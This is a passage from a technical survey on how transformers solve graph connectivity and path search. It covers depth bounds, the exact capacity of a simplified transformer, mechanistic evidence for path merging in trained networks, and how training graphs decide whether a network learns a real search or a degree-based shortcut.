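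*Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity* describes the conjecture as widely believed, but *Equivalence Classes and Conditional Hardness in Massively Parallel Computations* (2020) says it is unclear whether it is true. If the conjecture is true, a transformer that decides connectivity for all graphs of diameter up to D needs depth of at least a constant times log D. This bound also requires that D be at least some fixed power of the input length, and that the width times the number of attention heads be at most D raised to a fixed power less than 1.

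Another argument, given briefly in *Lost in Tokenization* (2026), uses Boolean circuits. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, built from gates that compare a count with a threshold, can simulate any fixed-depth transformer. The problems these circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. Undirected connectivity is among the hardest problems in the class L, which contains everything a computer can solve with memory logarithmic in the input's size. If a fixed-depth transformer solved connectivity at every size, all of L would therefore be inside TC⁰. Complexity theorists generally expect that it isn't, but they have no proof. The argument also leaves open how quickly the number of layers has to grow, as *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out for a related task.

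*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a depth bound without any such assumption. However, the proof is for causally masked transformers composing a sequence of functions, which is a different problem from connectivity. The bound applies to L layers only if heads × width × bits of precision is at most n to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ. For two layers, that is n^(1/256), or about 1.06 when n is a million. The theorem describes a trend for enormous inputs and does not constrain any network someone would train.

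The number of layers needed depends heavily on width. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) shows that two attention layers can tell one ring from two once the width grows in proportion to n, the number of nodes. The rings have only n edges, so attention can collect the whole graph in one vector. General graphs can have far more edges, but a random compression shrinks them to slightly more than linear size while keeping enough information to decide connectivity with high probability. This method also needs only a constant number of layers, though the paper just sketches the proof.

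This does not contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows as any polynomial in n, because the two results count depth differently. Yehudai and colleagues let the feed-forward network at each position compute any function, so once the graph is gathered at one position, the network there can do the whole search. Merrill and Sabharwal allow that network only one hidden layer. Under their assumptions, the search has to happen across the transformer's own layers, and extra width cannot replace them.

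In the one experiment that varied both depth and width, adding layers helped much more than widening the network. The task was to track the running product of a sequence of permutations, not to search a graph. Networks needed about 4.8 more layers each time the sequence doubled in length, whereas doubling the width of a six-layer network extended the length it could handle by only about seven tokens.

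The conditional bound from parallel computing does little to determine how many layers a transformer needs for small graphs. Ye and colleagues trained standard transformers with vectors of 512 numbers on graphs with 20 vertices and at most 190 edges, so a whole graph fits easily into one vector.

### Retrieval, parallelizable and search tasks

The best known constructions for connectivity and shortest path need different resources, even though the two problems seem closely related. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) sorts graph problems into three classes. In the table, N is the number of vertices plus edges and ε is any small positive number.

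| Class | Examples | Sufficient depth | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Counting vertices or edges, checking whether an edge exists, finding a vertex's degree (its number of edges) | 1 layer | O(log N) |
| Parallelizable | Undirected connectivity, checking for cycles | O(log N) | O(N^ε) |
| Search | Shortest path, diameter, directed reachability | O(log N) | O(N^(1/2 + ε)) |

A single layer cannot solve connectivity, cycle checking or shortest path unless width times heads grows almost in proportion to N. The proof relies on no conjecture, so the boundary between retrieval tasks and these harder tasks is firm. The boundary between parallelizable and search tasks is less certain, because it reflects the parallel algorithms that people have found, and nobody has shown that a narrower network must fail on search tasks.

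"Search" is a misleading name for the harder class, because deciding undirected connectivity also means exploring a graph. Reachability belongs to the harder class only when the edges have a direction. Two vertices joined by an undirected edge can reach exactly the same vertices, so a parallel algorithm can merge them and continue with a smaller graph. Merging "bird" and "warm-blooded" in the directed Alice graph would be a mistake, since being warm-blooded does not make Alice a bird. The next-vertex task on directed graphs therefore belongs to the harder class, while the matrix task of Ye and colleagues, which uses undirected graphs, belongs to the easier one. Shortest path is in the harder class even on undirected graphs.

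Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues left open whether blank padding tokens could replace the extra width in search tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction indicates that they can for directed reachability, since its width stays fixed while the padding grows.

### An exact limit for a simplified transformer

A bound such as O(log D) leaves the constant unspecified, so it cannot tell an experimenter whether two layers are enough for a diameter of 9. Ye and colleagues obtain an exact figure by simplifying the network. Their "disentangled" transformer has no feed-forward layers, and each attention layer appends its result to the existing vectors instead of adding it to them, so that nothing gets overwritten. The input already has one row per vertex, listing that vertex's neighbours. With h for the matrix of all the vectors and W for a layer's weights, the network starts from h = [I, A], where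 I is the identity matrix, and each layer appends

(1/n) ReLU(h W hᵀ) h.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix h appears three times because attention uses the current state for its queries, its keys and the values it copies.

If W is the identity matrix, all the entries are nonnegative and ReLU changes nothing, so the layer computes h hᵀ h. In the first layer, h hᵀ is I + A², and multiplying by h gives the two blocks I + A² and A + A³, apart from the factor 1/n. The highest power of A therefore rises from 1 to 3. Each later layer also triples it, because Aᵐ · Aᵐ · Aᵐ = A³ᵐ, so after L layers the highest power is 3ᴸ. The network's output is the sum of all the blocks, so the entry for a pair of nodes is positive exactly when the distance between them is at most 3ᴸ.

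On the ten-vertex chain, this takes two layers. After the first layer, each vertex's vector covers every vertex within three edges. In the second layer, the query from vertex 1 covers vertices up to 4, and the key from vertex 7 covers vertices down to 4. Both include vertex 4, so vertex 1 attends to vertex 7 and copies its value, which covers vertices up to 10.

Ye and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.3 that, for every L, there is an L-layer disentangled transformer that correctly determines connectivity for every pair of vertices in every graph of diameter at most 3ᴸ.

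The tripling depends on the form of the input as well as on attention. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* gives a construction that starts from an edge list and first has to collect each vertex's neighbours. With k ≥ 3 layers, it looks ahead 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps, which is nine steps for six layers. Six layers can reach further, since the six-layer network of Saparov and colleagues managed lookaheads of 20.

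### Why no choice of weights does better

Theorem 4.5 gives the matching upper limit on diameter. If n is at least (7/3) · 3ᴸ + 2, every L-layer disentangled transformer with nonnegative weights gives a wrong answer on some n-vertex graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. For two layers, the graph has diameter 10 and at least 23 vertices. Ye and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible networks into two cases.

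**The network connects two vertices falsely.** Suppose that on some graph, a layer gives a positive attention score to two vertices that no path joins. The layer then copies an entry for one into the vector of the other. With nonnegative weights, later layers cannot cancel that entry, so the final answer marks the pair as connected. The score is positive because of particular entries in the layer before, and each of those depends on at most three entries from the layer before that. Traced back to the input, the error depends on at most 4 · 3ᴸ⁻¹ vertices. Ye and colleagues keep those vertices and the relevant edges, and join 3ᴸ + 2 of the remaining vertices into a separate chain. The new graph has diameter 3ᴸ + 1 and still produces the false connection. For two layers, the error needs up to 12 vertices and the chain needs 11, which explains the requirement of 23.

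**The network never connects anything falsely.** In this case, each number in a vertex's vector stands for one particular vertex. Suppose that before some layer these numbers can be positive only for vertices within distance r. For information about j to reach i through k, the vectors of i and k must match on some common vertex a. (If they could match on two different vertices, a graph with those vertices in separate pieces would produce a false connection.) So i is within r of a, a is within r of k, and k is within r of j, which puts j at most 3r from i. The input covers a distance of 1, so L layers cover at most 3ᴸ, and the network misses any connected pair further apart.

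The theorem says that no two-layer network of this kind can get every graph right once diameters exceed 9. Such a network can still be right about some graphs with larger diameters. For example, a network that always answers yes is right about every connected graph, whatever its diameter, and wrong about all the others. Ye and colleagues call the largest diameter at which a network can get every graph right its capacity.

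### The measured cut-offs

Ye and colleagues trained disentangled transformers of two depths on a billion random graphs each, then measured their accuracy on new pairs of nodes at each distance. Both transformers were at least 99 per cent accurate up to the predicted distance limit and unreliable beyond it.

| Network | Vertices in the graphs | Predicted limit | Last reliable distance |
|---|---|---|---|
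| Disentangled, 2 layers | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Disentangled, 3 layers | 64 | 27 | 27 |
| Standard, 2 layers | 20 | none proved | 9 |

These results go somewhat beyond the theorem. Training could produce negative weights, which the proof excludes, and the three-layer experiment used 64 vertices, one fewer than the proof requires. The standard transformer's agreement is more surprising, because it has feed-forward layers and adds its results together. Like the simplified version, though, its attention uses ReLU divided by the number of vertices, whereas language models normally use softmax, which turns the scores into proportions that sum to one.

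Accuracy at a given distance covers only pairs connected by a path, so it reflects missed connections but not false ones. The standard two-layer network could therefore be reliable up to distance 9 on random graphs and still fail on nearly all graphs made of two ten-vertex chains, where one wrong entry out of 400 counts as a failure.

### Suitable weights and trained weights

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2024, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky described the lack of a theory of learning as an open problem. Ye and colleagues have since analysed training for their simplified network and found that the outcome depends on the mix of graphs.

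How easy it is to construct a transformer that solves a task is also a poor guide to how easily transformers learn it. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues trained transformers with 60 million parameters on a benchmark of random graphs. With 100,000 examples, the transformers scored 97 per cent on shortest path, a search task, but only 92 per cent on finding a vertex's degree, which a single layer can do. With 1,000 examples, they scored 32 per cent on degree, while a graph neural network, which passes messages only along the graph's edges, scored 99 per cent. A later summary, *Understanding Transformer reasoning capabilities via graph algorithms* (Sanford and Fatemi, 2024), attributes such differences to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture to learn certain kinds of solution when examples are few.

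The theorems also concern the worst case, so a network counts as failing even if it is wrong about only one graph in a billion. The benchmark's random graphs do not resemble the long, thin ones used in the proofs. A network with too few layers to handle every graph can still score well on the graphs it is trained on.

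## The algorithm found inside trained models

Saparov and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability to learn what their trained networks compute. This approach traces how the numbers inside a network produce its answer until researchers can describe the computation as an algorithm. The team concluded that the networks search from every vertex in parallel, with a range that can double at each layer, and named this algorithm exponential path merging.

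The researchers designed the networks with this analysis in mind. Each layer has a single attention head, so it computes only one set of attention weights. The input vectors also keep the token and its position in separate entries, whereas many language models add the two.

### Reconstructing the computation for one input

The method analyzes one problem at a time and requires no guess about the algorithm beforehand. It examines attention operations, where one position copies information from another in a particular layer. A six-layer network with 128 input tokens has 98,304 possible operations, so most of the work is finding the few that matter.

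1. Run the network normally. Record all the attention weights and the logits, which are the scores for the possible answers.
2. In the last layer, take each weight with which the final position attends to another position. Set it to zero, and in a separate run set it to the largest weight in its row. Keep the operation if either change lowers the logit of the network's answer by more than α = 0.4.
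3. Change the weights in all the earlier layers in the same way. Keep an operation if the change lowers that logit by more than 0.4, or if it shifts the logarithm of a weight kept in step 2 by more than √d/κ₁. Here d is the length of the vectors and κ₁ = 20.
4. Find out what each remaining operation depends on. Replace one vertex number with a number that does not occur in the input, or set the code for one position to zero. The operation depends on that feature if the match between query and key changes by more than √d/κ₂, with κ₂ = 10.
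5. Link the operations from the input upwards, and discard any that have no route to the output.

Saparov and colleagues test whether an attention weight matters by raising it, because in some layers a position attends strongly to every token except one, and the small weight on that token carries the information.

Step 4 uses activation patching, which means inserting values from a run on an altered input into the original run. The researchers alter the query and the key separately and hold the earlier layers' attention fixed, so that the result reflects only the operation under study. In the Alice problem, suppose the 6 in the edge 3 6 attends to the 3 in the edge 8 3. If replacing vertex 3 in the query weakens the match, and replacing it in the key does too, the operation depends on both positions containing a 3.

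Step 5 then checks whether they do. At the input, each position contains only its own token and position, so the position of the 6 has no information about the 3 beside it. An earlier operation must have copied the 3 there. If the method has found such an operation, the later one counts as explainable, and the position of the 6 now also contains the features that the operation used. Otherwise, the later operation remains unexplained.

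This analysis requires L × n² × m × F forward passes, where L is the number of layers, n the input length, m the number of problems and F the number of features to alter. With 41 vertex numbers and 128 positions, a single problem takes about 17 million passes. Doubling the input length multiplies the number of passes by about eight, because n² quadruples and F roughly doubles. This is practical for a network whose vectors have 16 entries, but hardly practical for a large language model.

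### Path merging on a small graph

In path merging, each vertex's vector stores a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, the vertex attends to a vertex at the outer limit of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own. All vertices do this in parallel, including those that turn out to be irrelevant.

Take a start with two branches of nine edges each. One runs through the vertices a, b, c and so on to i, which is the goal, and the other runs from j to r. The lookahead is 9. The network has to choose between a and j:

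| After layer | a copies the set of | Set held by a | Set held by j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | a | j |
| 1 | b | a, b | j, k |
| 2 | b | a to c | j to l |
| 3 | c | a to e | j to n |
| 4 | e | a to i | j to r |

Vertex a copies from b twice, because after the first layer b's set has grown to include c. The range of a's set then doubles with each layer, from 2 edges to 4 and then 8, as in repeated squaring. After four layers, a's set contains the goal and j's does not, so a is the right answer. The later layers can carry this result to the final position of the input, where the network answers.

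The model can match a position with its partner either by finding a vertex number that occurs in both sets or by using the positions of tokens in the edge list to find a vertex one step beyond that position's set. Saparov and colleagues count both as path merges. The doubling resembles that of the hand-built network in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*.

### How often the analysis finds it

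The researchers applied the method to 2,000 problems that the networks had not seen in training: 100 from the naive generator and 100 balanced ones at each lookahead from 1 to 19. They kept only the operations that were path merges or that copied from vertices reachable from the start or the goal. A problem counted as explained by path merging if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken sequence of merges led from its token in the first layer to the final position in the last layer.

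For the network trained on balanced graphs of all lookaheads, path merging explained between 92 and 99 per cent of the problems at each lookahead, and 97 per cent of the naive problems. In an untrained network with random weights, used as a control, it explained 5 per cent of the naive problems, 5 per cent of those with a lookahead of 1, and none of the rest. The method therefore does not find path merging in every transformer.

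But a problem can count as explained even when the network gets it wrong. Comparing these shares with the accuracies of the same networks makes this clear:

| Training graphs | Lookahead tested | Correct answers | Problems explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, all lookaheads | 19 | 98% | 92% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 1 | 100% | 76% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 12 | 100% | 99% |
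| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 19 | 50% | 84% |
| Naive | 4 | 93% | 97% |
| Naive | 5 | 26% | 88% |

Balanced graphs with a lookahead of 5 have between two and eight main branches at the start, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The network trained on naive graphs did no better than that, yet 88 per cent of its answers counted as explained by path merging. Allowing for sampling error, at least 62 of every 100 problems must have been both explained and wrong. At a lookahead of 19, the graphs have room for only two branches. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 was also guessing there, yet 84 per cent of the problems counted as explained.

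A problem can count as explained even if the network answers it incorrectly. Steps 2 and 3 identify whatever influenced the network's answer, right or wrong, and the criterion requires only that information about each vertex on the correct path reached the final position through merges. It does not cover whether the network then compared the branches and chose correctly.

The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also solved some problems in ways that path merging did not explain. At a lookahead of 1, it was always right, but path merging explained only 76 per cent of the problems. It may have solved the others by a simpler rule, since the goal is directly next to the start at that lookahead. The method may also have missed some merges, because it alters one attention weight at a time. If two operations carry the same information, removing either one may have little effect.

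### Merges smaller than they could be

Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. In the third layer of the example, a could copy from b instead of c, but its set would then extend only to d, one edge short of what was possible.

In the network trained on all lookaheads, the share of maximal merges ranged from 69 per cent at lookaheads of 2 to 4 up to 86 per cent at 19. In the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, it ranged from 65 to 80 per cent. The researchers use this difference to explain why the second network failed on longer searches. Five layers of maximal merges would cover 16 edges and six would cover 32, so a network that always merged maximally should handle lookaheads well beyond 12 without further training. But a six-layer network has more layers than it needs for lookaheads up to 12. It can make some smaller merges and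 still answer every training example correctly, in which case improving those merges would barely reduce the loss. The second network's accuracy was still 96 per cent at a lookahead of 14, but fell to 67 per cent at 16 and to chance at 19.

This reasonably explains why training did not produce an unlimited search, but it may not fully explain the errors. The network trained on all lookaheads also made many smaller merges, and it succeeded. If the other network's merges had simply run out of range at a lookahead of 19, the sequences along the correct path should have had gaps, but by the researchers' own criterion, 84 per cent of the problems had none. Something else therefore went wrong in at least a third of the problems. The merges may have been too weak to determine the answer, or the last layers may have failed to use the result.

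### Forwards or backwards

A network could equally well search backwards from the goal by storing, for each vertex, the vertices that lead to it. In the example, the set for the goal i would first gain h, and after four layers it would contain every vertex from a to i. The right answer is then the neighbour of the start that belongs to the goal's set.

To find out which direction the networks search, Saparov and colleagues analysed 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 and recorded the distance between the two vertices in each merge along the correct path. In the network trained on all lookaheads, vertices mostly copied from the vertex one step closer to the start in layers 1 and 2, two steps closer in layer 3, and four steps closer in layer 4. This is a backward search, and the distances match those expected under maximal merging. They are the paper's most specific evidence for path merging,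 since a search advancing one edge per layer would not produce the sequence 1, 1, 2, 4.

The network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 had a less regular pattern. Most merges in layers 1 and 4 fitted a backward search, while most in layers 2 and 3 fitted a forward one. The researchers suggest that the direction may depend on the random starting weights. But the two networks were also trained on different data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the starting weights.

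### An earlier analysis, on trees

A year earlier, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) had found a backward search in a similar network, which also had six layers with one attention head each but used a causal mask. They trained it on 150,000 binary trees of 16 vertices to write out the path from the root to a given leaf. It got the entire path right on 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

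The network works backwards from the goal, which involves no choices in a tree, just as in a star. Its first layer copies the source of each edge into the position of its target and copies the goal into the final position. In each later layer, the final position attends to the edge that ends at the vertex it has just reached and copies in that edge's source. Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that do this deduction heads. With six layers, the network can trace back at most five edges this way.

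They tested this account with causal scrubbing, which makes a stricter demand on a hypothesis than activation patching does. If the head in layer ℓ really supplies the vertex ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same vertex there. The researchers made such swaps and calculated how much of the network's performance survived:

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

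The three terms are the losses with the swap, with uniform guessing and with the intact network. The result is 1 if the swap leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss to the level of uniform guessing. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 1. On longer paths, the account still described most of what the first four layers did, but it failed for the last two layers.

For those longer paths, the network also uses a mechanism that Brinkmann and colleagues had already named path merging. It uses positions whose information it no longer needs, such as those of the commas between edges, as working memory, and runs additional climbs there from other vertices. If the final position has climbed from G through C to B, and a comma's position holds a climb from B through E to A, the network can join the two at B and move up two edges at once. When the researchers replaced the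 contents of these positions with those from other trees, predictions were unaffected for paths of up to four edges and hardly changed for paths of five, but became considerably worse for longer paths.

According to both analyses, a transformer can build partial paths at many positions and join them where they overlap. In the tree network, joining supplements a climb of one edge per layer, whereas in the network trained on balanced graphs it is the main operation from the beginning. The training graphs may account for the difference, since six layers that each advance one edge cannot reach a lookahead of 20. Vertices in balanced graphs can also have several parents, so a backward search in them must track a set of vertices rather than a single chain. The evidence from trees is limited because Brinkmann and colleagues trained on shuffled edge lists but analysed only lists that run from the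 leaves up to the root.

They also found that the last two layers apply a rule that involves no search, which raises the scores of the current vertex's children unless they are leaves. A leaf can be the right next step only at the end of the path, so this rule improves the network's guesses when the goal is too far away for the climb. A network that reaches 99.7 per cent accuracy can therefore combine a real search with a shortcut, and this would not be clear from its accuracy alone.

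### Later evidence

Experiments on star-shaped graphs also support the backward account. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained small eight-layer transformers on these graphs and measured the share of attention to edges that fell on the branch leading to the goal. When training failed, the share was about 1/k for k branches, as it would be if attention were spread evenly. It was substantially higher when training succeeded with three or more branches, and attention followed the path from the goal back to the start.

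With two branches, the share was about one half whether or not the network had learned the task. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network can follow one branch forwards and, if the goal isn't there, choose the other. Attention weights are weaker evidence than interventions, because a network can attend to something without using it. But the errors of larger models also fit the backward account. When Xu and colleagues trained language models on stars of one depth and tested them on deeper ones, the wrong answers were mostly vertices further along the correct branch. A backward search from the goal would end at such a vertex if it stopped too early, but a forward search that took the wrong branch would not.

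*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, a 2025 theoretical paper, builds on the tree task. It treats finding the goal-to-root path as the easier problem and a necessary part of finding the root-to-goal path. The network in that paper writes out its steps, so the result does not establish what happens inside a single forward pass.

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) also finds merging, using a different tracing method. In path problems, the transformers merged edges step by step across the layers, with several merges early on. In denser graphs, merging tended to happen in higher layers. This is consistent with partial results being combined into larger ones, but it does not establish that the range doubles. The simplified networks of Ye and colleagues also extend every vertex's reach in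 parallel, by computing powers of the adjacency matrix.

Training can also produce methods other than path merging. *Spectral Journey* (2025) examined transformers trained to predict shortest paths and found that they rely on distances between the vectors that represent edges. According to the same paper, earlier researchers had found a very similar algorithm, which used distances between vertices, in models trained to find any path through a directed acyclic graph. With such a method, the network chooses a step because it appears closer to the goal, without building a set of reachable vertices. This finding does not contradict the analysis by Saparov and colleagues, because the tasks and input formats differ from the balanced next-vertex task. However, their conclusion may not apply to every transformer trained on paths.

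Even a single network can use several rules together. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) removed components one by one from two five-layer transformers trained to make two hops through a sequence. The remaining components included the four in the textbook solution and a few others that raised accuracy but are not part of any standard account. An analysis that discards every operation outside its chosen categories, as the test for path merging does, would miss these extra components. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time on some problems.

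A circuit that is sufficient for an answer may not be the only one. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) searched transformers for small sets of components that could preserve a given prediction by themselves. The searches succeeded on 85 per cent of predictions when they started from a random set, and on 89 per cent when they started from components already identified as required. About a fifth of the time, the resulting sets had no component in common.

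Causal scrubbing could test path merging more directly. If a vertex's vector stores a set of reachable vertices, replacing it with a vector from another graph in which the same vertex has the same set should not change the answer. Saparov and colleagues report no experiment of this kind.

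## When training finds the algorithm and when it finds a shortcut

For the matrix version of the task, Ye and colleagues developed a theory of whether training will find a search or a cruder rule. They wanted to explain why their two-layer transformer was almost perfect on random graphs but failed on graphs made of two ten-vertex chains. It had trained on a billion random graphs, each used only once, so a shortage of data is an unlikely cause. The chains are also within the capacity of the simplified two-layer transformer.

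Each training graph had 20 vertices, and each possible edge was present with probability 0.08, which gives 15.2 edges on average. Connecting 20 vertices takes at least 19 edges, so most of these graphs fall into several pieces, and about a fifth of their vertices have no edges. The degree of a vertex, meaning the number of edges it has, is therefore a useful clue to whether it is connected to another vertex. A vertex without edges is connected only to itself, and two vertices with several edges each probably both belong to the largest piece.

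In a graph of two equal chains, vertex degrees don't indicate which vertices are connected. Every vertex has two edges except the four at the ends, which have one, and each vertex has a counterpart of the same degree in the other chain. Half of the 400 entries in the connectivity matrix are for pairs in different chains, and a network that relies on degrees cannot distinguish these from pairs in the same chain.

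Degrees alone could not have made the network almost perfect on random graphs either, since they do not determine which vertices are in the same component. The network must have used degrees and also composed edges to some extent, and the theory separates these two contributions.

### A local part and a global part

In the simplified, "disentangled" transformer, each layer has one weight matrix W, which determines how strongly each vertex attends to every other. Vertex numbers are arbitrary, so renumbering the vertices should do nothing to a layer's output except renumber it. Ye and colleagues prove that a layer with nonnegative weights has this property exactly when its matrix has the form

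W = A_ℓ ⊗ I + B_ℓ ⊗ J.

Here I is the n × n identity matrix and J is the n × n matrix of ones, where n is the number of vertices in the graph. A_ℓ and B_ℓ are small matrices of coefficients for layer ℓ, and A_ℓ is unrelated to the adjacency matrix A. The matrix A_ℓ ⊗ I is made of blocks, each equal to one entry of A_ℓ times I. For 20 vertices, the first layer's W has 40 × 40 = 1,600 entries, but in this form it has only eight free parameters.

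If swapping any two vertices must leave a block unchanged, all its diagonal entries must be equal, and so must all its off-diagonal entries. The block is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix I plus a multiple of the all-ones matrix J.

The first layer shows what each part does. Its input is h = [I, A], and it computes the attention scores h W hᵀ. Write a and b for the entries of A₁ and B₁, and dᵢ for the degree of vertex i, counting its self-loop. The score between vertices i and k is then the sum of

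local: a₁₁ Iᵢₖ + (a₁₂ + a₂₁) Aᵢₖ + a₂₂ (A²)ᵢₖ

global: b₁₁ + b₂₁ dᵢ + b₁₂ dₖ + b₂₂ dᵢ dₖ

The local part is positive only if i and k are at most two edges apart. It carries out the matrix-power algorithm that gives L layers a range of 3ᴸ.

The global part gives every pair of vertices i and k a score that grows with their degrees, regardless of whether a path joins them, and the layer copies information between vertices according to that score. In effect, the network predicts that two high-degree vertices are connected to each other.

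Two separate cliques, groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other, show the error clearly. In two cliques of ten, each vertex has degree 10 with its self-loop, so the product dᵢ dₖ is 100 for every pair, whether or not the two vertices share a clique. For two inner vertices of the same chain, the product is only 9. A rule based on the product would therefore score a false connection between the cliques higher than a true one along a chain, and no threshold could classify both correctly. The cliques are otherwise the easiest case, because every connected pair has an edge in the input.

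A network that uses its global part answers correctly on a smaller range of graphs than it otherwise could. Ye and colleagues prove that if a disentangled transformer with nonnegative weights treats all vertices alike and reaches its full capacity, its global part must be zero or have no effect on the output.

The researchers trained disentangled transformers of one, two and three layers from random weights, without imposing this form, and all of them converged to something close to it. The evidence is less direct for standard transformers. Their outputs respond to renumbering almost as they should, but a standard layer has several weight matrices and a feed-forward network, so its weights do not split neatly into two parts.

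### The forces during training

The analysis of training concerns whether gradient descent makes the global part grow or shrink. The network gives each pair a score z ≥ 0, and the formula φ = 1 − e^(−αz), where α is a positive constant, turns that score into the probability that the pair is connected. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true answers.

Suppose the global part grows slightly, and let D be the resulting rise in a pair's score. Averaged over the training graphs, the loss changes in proportion to

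(sum of D over disconnected pairs) − (sum of D × (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs).

If this is positive, gradient descent shrinks the global part, and if it is negative, the global part grows. A disconnected pair always has weight 1. The weight of a connected pair falls as the network gets better at recognising it, from 9 at φ = 0.1 to 1 at φ = 0.5 and about 0.01 at φ = 0.99.

Early in training, the network detects hardly any connections, so the connected pairs carry large weights and both parts grow. Ye and colleagues observed this phase for about 200 of 10,000 steps in a one-layer network trained on 4,096 random graphs of eight vertices. They measured each part by its share of the sum of squared weights. Both shares rose at first, partly because random initial weights have neither form. The local share then kept rising while the global share fell.

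What happens after the easy pairs depends on the training graphs:

| Training graph | Push on the local part | Push on the global part |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected, diameter within capacity | Up | Down, once the network recognises the easy pairs |
| Connected, diameter within capacity | Up | Up, but fading as the local part learns the pairs |
| Connected, diameter beyond capacity | Up, from the pairs within range | Up, and lasting |

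The pairs in the last row cause the problem. If two vertices are connected but more than 3ᴸ edges apart, the local part gives them a score of zero however long training continues. Only the global part can raise that score, so training on such pairs keeps strengthening it. Disconnected graphs are just as important because they penalize the global part. Without them, answering yes for every pair would be correct.

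The table leaves out disconnected graphs that contain a long piece. At the density of the first experiment, these matter more than connected graphs because so few graphs are connected. By the formula, their distant pairs reward the global part, while their disconnected pairs penalise it.

Such distant pairs are rare in that experiment. A path of ten edges would use about two thirds of the edges in a typical graph, and counting the possible paths shows that fewer than one pair in a hundred is connected at a distance of more than nine. Even so few pairs could spoil the result, because at φ = 0.01 a connected pair has 99 times the weight of a disconnected one, and once the network has learned the nearer pairs, the distant ones account for much of the remaining loss.

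Part of that imbalance comes from the loss. With the more common sigmoid function, a missed connection exerts a force of at most 1 on the score, so a few distant pairs would have less influence. The theory predicts the direction of each force more reliably than its size.

Looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, show a related bias. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* proves that any structure still unresolved at the training depth pulls the block towards a uniform term, which eventually creates false connections.

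### What the theorems assume

The convergence results of Ye and colleagues apply to a simpler procedure than ordinary training. The weights start out nonnegative and in the two-part form. Gradient steps preserve that form, and the procedure sets any weight that would become negative to zero. It uses population gradients, which are averages over the entire distribution of random graphs, whereas ordinary training estimates gradients from batches. The objective also includes a small penalty on large weights, which keeps them from growing without limit.

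Under these assumptions, the weights approach stationary points, where no permitted small change would reduce the objective to first order. The proof does not rule out the weights alternating between several such points. By the main theorem, the global part is zero at any stationary point where the disconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the global part is not zero. At a stationary point, the push from the data along the global part and the push from the weight penalty must sum to zero. But both are positive, the first by the theorem's condition and the second because the weights are not zero.

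Nobody can check the condition from the training graphs alone, because the weights φ and D depend on what the network has learned. The results in the table are closer to conditions on the data, but Ye and colleagues derive them at points where the global part is already zero. They show whether a shortcut would start to grow, but not whether one that has become large would disappear. The claim that a network learns the algorithm when most training graphs are within capacity rests on these results together with experiments.

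Removing the global part also does not guarantee a complete search. A network with a zero global part never marks separate pieces as connected, but it could still miss connections within its range. If the training graphs contain connected pairs that the network has not learned, those pairs always push the local part in the right direction.

### Training only on graphs within capacity

The theory suggests fixing this by discarding every training graph whose diameter exceeds 3ᴸ. This filter keeps the disconnected graphs that penalise the shortcut and removes the distant pairs that reward it. It also preserves the symmetry the analysis depends on, since renumbering a graph's nodes does not change its diameter.

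Ye and colleagues first compared two training sets on the one-layer network, whose capacity is 3. When they trained on all random graphs, the final weights were mostly local, but some of the global part remained. When they trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the local share rose to nearly 100 per cent and the global part never grew.

They then repeated the original experiment with the standard two-layer transformer, training it only on graphs with diameters of at most 9. This network solved the graphs of two ten-vertex chains, which the network trained on unrestricted graphs could not. It also did better on two separate cliques, which test specifically for false connections. A network could improve on chains just by recognising longer paths, but cliques have no long paths, so better answers there suggest that this network relied less on degrees.

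The two networks had the same architecture and differed only in their training graphs, so this comparison is the best evidence that the theory applies beyond the simplified transformer. It also shows that the unrestricted training data caused the original failure, because two standard layers can represent a solution that works on the chains, and training can find it.

The filter does not need to be perfect. The researchers mixed graphs within and beyond capacity in different proportions and measured the share of all vertex pairs that were connected but out of range. As long as this share was small, the local part remained dominant and the network still made perfect predictions on two-chain graphs. Some tolerance is expected because the global part grows only if the reward from distant pairs exceeds the penalty from false connections. How much a network tolerates presumably depends on its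 depth, the loss and the density of the graphs, so the result for one layer and eight vertices does not give a threshold for the two-layer network. That network went wrong with fewer than one pair in a hundred out of range.

Making the graphs easier still did not help. The researchers trained one-layer networks with three different limits on diameter and tested them on eight-vertex graphs containing two chains, with problem sizes of 2 and 3:

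| Largest diameter in training | Chains of size 2 | Chains of size 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (below capacity) | Learned | Not learned |
| 3 (at capacity) | Learned | Learned |
| 4 (beyond capacity) | Poor | Poor |

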